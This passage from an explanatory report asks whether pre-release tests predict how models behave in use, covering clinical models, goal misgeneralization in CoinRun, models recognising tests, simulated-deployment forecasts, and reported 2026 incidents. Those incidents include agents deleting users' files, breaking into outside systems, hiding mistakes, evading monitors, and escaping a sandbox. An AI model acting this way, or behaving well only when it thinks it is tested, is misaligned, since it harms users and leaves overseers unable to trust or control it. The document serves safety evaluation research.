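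A supplier also needs external validation to decide whether a model is worth offering. It can't rely on training methods designed to make a model work everywhere, because *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* found that the ones it tested brought no consistent gain on unaltered chest X-rays.

### Estimating performance before the model is in use

A new hospital usually has records of its patients before it has outcomes to test a model on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses those records to estimate how large a model's errors will be at the new hospital. The method corrects for two problems at once: the new hospital has a different mix of patients, and the original hospital has outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test.

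Let $L$ be the model's error on a patient with characteristics $X$, and let $D$ be 1 if the old hospital recorded that patient's outcome and 0 if not. The expected error at the new hospital is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(X)}{p_{\text{old}}(X)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(X)} \cdot L\right],$$

where $\pi(X)$ is the chance that the old hospital tests such a patient. The first fraction gives more weight to kinds of patient who are more common at the new hospital. The second gives more weight to kinds of patient whom the old hospital rarely tests.

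In an invented example, the model is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Older patients make up 20% of patients at the old hospital and 60% at the new one. The old hospital tests 25% of its younger patients and 75% of its older ones.

| Correction | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| For who was tested | 14.0% |
| For the mix of patients | 26.4% |
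| For both | 22.0% (correct) |

Correcting only for testing gives a worse estimate than the 18.6%, and correcting only for the patient mix overshoots. Ulichney and Coston's full estimator also predicts the error for each new patient directly, then uses the weighted old patients to correct those predictions. This makes it less sensitive to mistakes in either the predictions or the weights.

The method relies on four assumptions:

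- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who were tested have the same risk as those who weren't.
- Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals.
- The old hospital tests at least some patients of every kind.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

Ulichney and Coston tried the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, and their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. When they used real laboratory results, such as signs of heart trouble, the estimates sometimes differed considerably from the unadjusted error. Nobody could check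 which was right, because the untested patients had no results.

In further simulations, the estimates became more biased as the relation between characteristics and outcomes differed more between hospitals. The same happened when doctors chose whom to test using information missing from the records. Neither of the first two assumptions can be tested directly with the available data, and both are doubtful in medicine. Doctors often order a test because of something they see at the bedside, and two hospitals may treat the same condition differently.

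A supplier with a track record could check how much these problems matter in practice. For each hospital using its model, it could estimate the model's error from earlier hospitals' data and compare that estimate with the error the hospital later measured. If the estimates had been close at many varied hospitals, the estimate for the next hospital would deserve more trust, even if the model's accuracy had varied widely.

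## Language models and agents after release

Chatbot developers can also check their forecasts against later results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's new models would misbehave and then measured how often they did. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates, but one was off by a factor of 21. Forecasting is harder for agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or browsing the web. An agent can stay skilful in a new setting but pursue the wrong aim, and it may be able to tell a test from real use.

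### Skill and aims

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent practised on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

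They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent earns little reward in the new setting because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour, so no one could tell from a perfect score on all 100,000 levels which goal the agent had learned.

A score in the new levels can also overstate how often an agent pursues the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it 55.5% of the time by running into it.

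Varying the training levels helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Small variations don't always work, though. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area.

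To separate a wrong aim from a lack of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal $R$, which gives the path a probability of

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of sum over fixed rules that turn what the agent sees into a move. If reward is low but the first probability is higher, the agent has a wrong aim. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that wandered after a change of starting point. Nobody can do this sum for a large model, because it needs a list of every goal the model might have.

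### Telling a test from real use

In CoinRun, the coin's position was the same in every training level. Tests before release similarly share the feature of being tests. If a language model can recognize them, it could behave well in all of them and differently with real users. A tumour classifier might do better on test slides by accident, but it cannot recognize that it is being tested.

Current models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed-source families. Some of this performance may reflect the choice of transcripts. Which model had written a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers, although it should have made no difference.

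Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same question about its own transcripts. They also checked how often its written reasoning mentioned an evaluation unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check on GPT-6 Astra by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator.

| Model | Measure | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Calls the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
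| GPT-5.2 | Mentions an evaluation unprompted, in tests of alignment | 1.2–26.8% | 0.02% |
| GPT-5.5 | Mentions an evaluation unprompted, in Apollo's tests | 27.7% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mentions an evaluation unprompted, in Apollo's tests | 41.1% | Not reported |

Tests of alignment check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned an evaluation in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. It may have recognized tests more often than that, since a model can notice a test without saying so in writing. When asked, GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, so more realistic tests should be harder to spot.

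Training can also make the problem worse. A talk by an evaluator who worked with OpenAI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes one long training run in which the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed their reasoning about evaluation, so recognizing the test had been making them look safer. Because the effect varies, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and acting on it as separate questions.

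A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse in it, if it concludes that its actions there have no real consequences. So the results can make the model look either better or worse than it is. Some developers and evaluators have discounted their own results because of this. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo likewise said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

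### How much a clean test is worth

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new model behaves well only in tests, and a 90% chance that it behaves well everywhere. If a model of the first type slips in each test with probability $s$, independently, then after $n$ clean tests the probability that we have one is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1 - s)^n}{0.1\,(1 - s)^n + 0.9}.$$

| Chance of a slip in each test | After 10 clean tests | After 50 | After 200 |
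|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 0.85% | Below 0.001% |

If the model never slips in tests, both types pass every one, so clean tests leave the probability at 10% no matter how many there are. If it slips in 5% of tests, 50 clean ones lower the probability to about 0.85%. The limits on failure rates calculated from failure-free records don't help with a model that never slips in tests, because they assume that real use is drawn from the same population as the tests.

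The value of $s$ depends on how well the model recognizes tests. Suppose it mistakes 10% of tests for real use and misbehaves in half of those, so that $s$ is 5%. If its successor mistakes only 1% of tests for real use, $s$ falls to 0.5%, and the same 50 clean tests are much weaker evidence, lowering the probability only to 8%.

The tests also have to be independent. The scenarios Anthropic set aside for Claude Haiku 4.5 were many similar variants of three basic situations. If 50 variants provide only as much evidence as three independent tests, the probability is still 8.7% with a 5% slip rate.

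In practice nobody knows $s$. If half of the 10% belongs to models that never slip and half to models that slip 5% of the time, 50 clean tests lower the total to 5.6%, and further clean tests can't bring it below 5.3%. To go lower, we would need tests the model can't recognize or another kind of evidence.

### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues used real conversations to build tests that are hard for a model to recognize as tests. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same grader scored real conversations with the new model. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as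 tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, and made forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect. In the 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, correctly predicted it in 7.

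On average, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, and that assumption gave the better forecast for 9 of the 20 behaviours. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where behaviour had changed substantially. The previous model's record was therefore a good forecast when behaviour stayed much the same, but safety tests most need to detect changes.

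The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the way tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

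The comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader overlooks, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which may stop being true when a model gains new abilities or tools.

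Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, networks and other programs. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate tool responses. When that model had access to the original code and past tool responses, a judge picked the imitation over the real record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Disguising the tests as real use therefore seems to work less well for agents. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such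 awareness. The forecast concerns use inside OpenAI, and the company cautions against treating it as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 allow a rougher check on the earlier evidence. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. This kind of failure was therefore foreseeable, though users couldn't estimate its frequency from a general warning.

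Test results could have been misleading on that question. OpenAI later tested Sol in simulated workplaces and measured a 2.9% rate of destructive actions. The rate was 0.0% when the model also had instructions about when to ask for approval, which users get by default. The model or its instructions may have changed since July, but a developer who saw only the second figure would have had little reason to expect lost files.

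The most serious case began during a test in which OpenAI's agents were attempting difficult hacking problems. The agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and also reached other companies' systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the alarm to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen by late June that the agents were willing to leave their assigned task, although the alarm didn't show how far they would get.

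OpenAI's agents also left about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found the posts and that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Before September, nobody outside the company could have used this episode to predict later ones.

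OpenAI then began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). These included models that hid mistakes and broke rules, according to *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026). Incidents of this kind were foreseeable, since OpenAI was already measuring how often its models deceived users about tools. In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

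A clean record after release may therefore mean only that nobody has found or reported the failures yet. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki incident, which leaves disclosure up to the company.

### A clean test after an incident

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test to see whether its next model would do something similar. The test used very hard hacking problems, with an easier, forbidden target planted in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't design any training specifically for this test, which makes the improvement more convincing.

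The UK AI Security Institute then gave Astra a similar test, again with hard hacking problems, but this time internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source software under a false identity. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

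A user who relied on Astra's perfect result on the first test would have wrongly expected it to stay within its task on a closely related one. It did so reliably only when the boundary was explicit. Its behavior on a real network is less certain, because the institute simulated everything and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of an environment as simulated before taking actions outside their task, so a model's belief that its targets are fake isn't a reliable safeguard.

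Other developers have also revised their judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent disclosures about models in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What developers add to a record

Tests can't establish how a model will behave, so developers also limit the harm it could do, for example by releasing it in stages. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then restricted that use for a period before making the model more widely available to staff. The early stages provide evidence that tests can't, because the model is doing real work. But they provide little evidence about rare failures or about uses that only a wider public will think of.

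Another approach is to monitor the model in use. OpenAI checks all of Astra's tool use, including its reasoning, and for internal work the system can alert people who can stop a task. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes starting other agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict the next failure, but it has to detect the failure in time. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

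Developers can also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing one makes it easier to see how much of the argument depends on test results. Li and colleagues argue that a safety case built on a test that models easily recognize must allow for the models behaving differently in real use. They recommend publishing a measure of how well models recognize the test beside each safety result.

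A safety case can rely partly on claims that don't depend on the model's aims, such as that it can't reach the internet or has no permission to delete files. Those claims need their own evidence. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test environment. While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's outside partners saw the model exploit a flaw in the sandbox meant to contain it and read files outside the sandbox.
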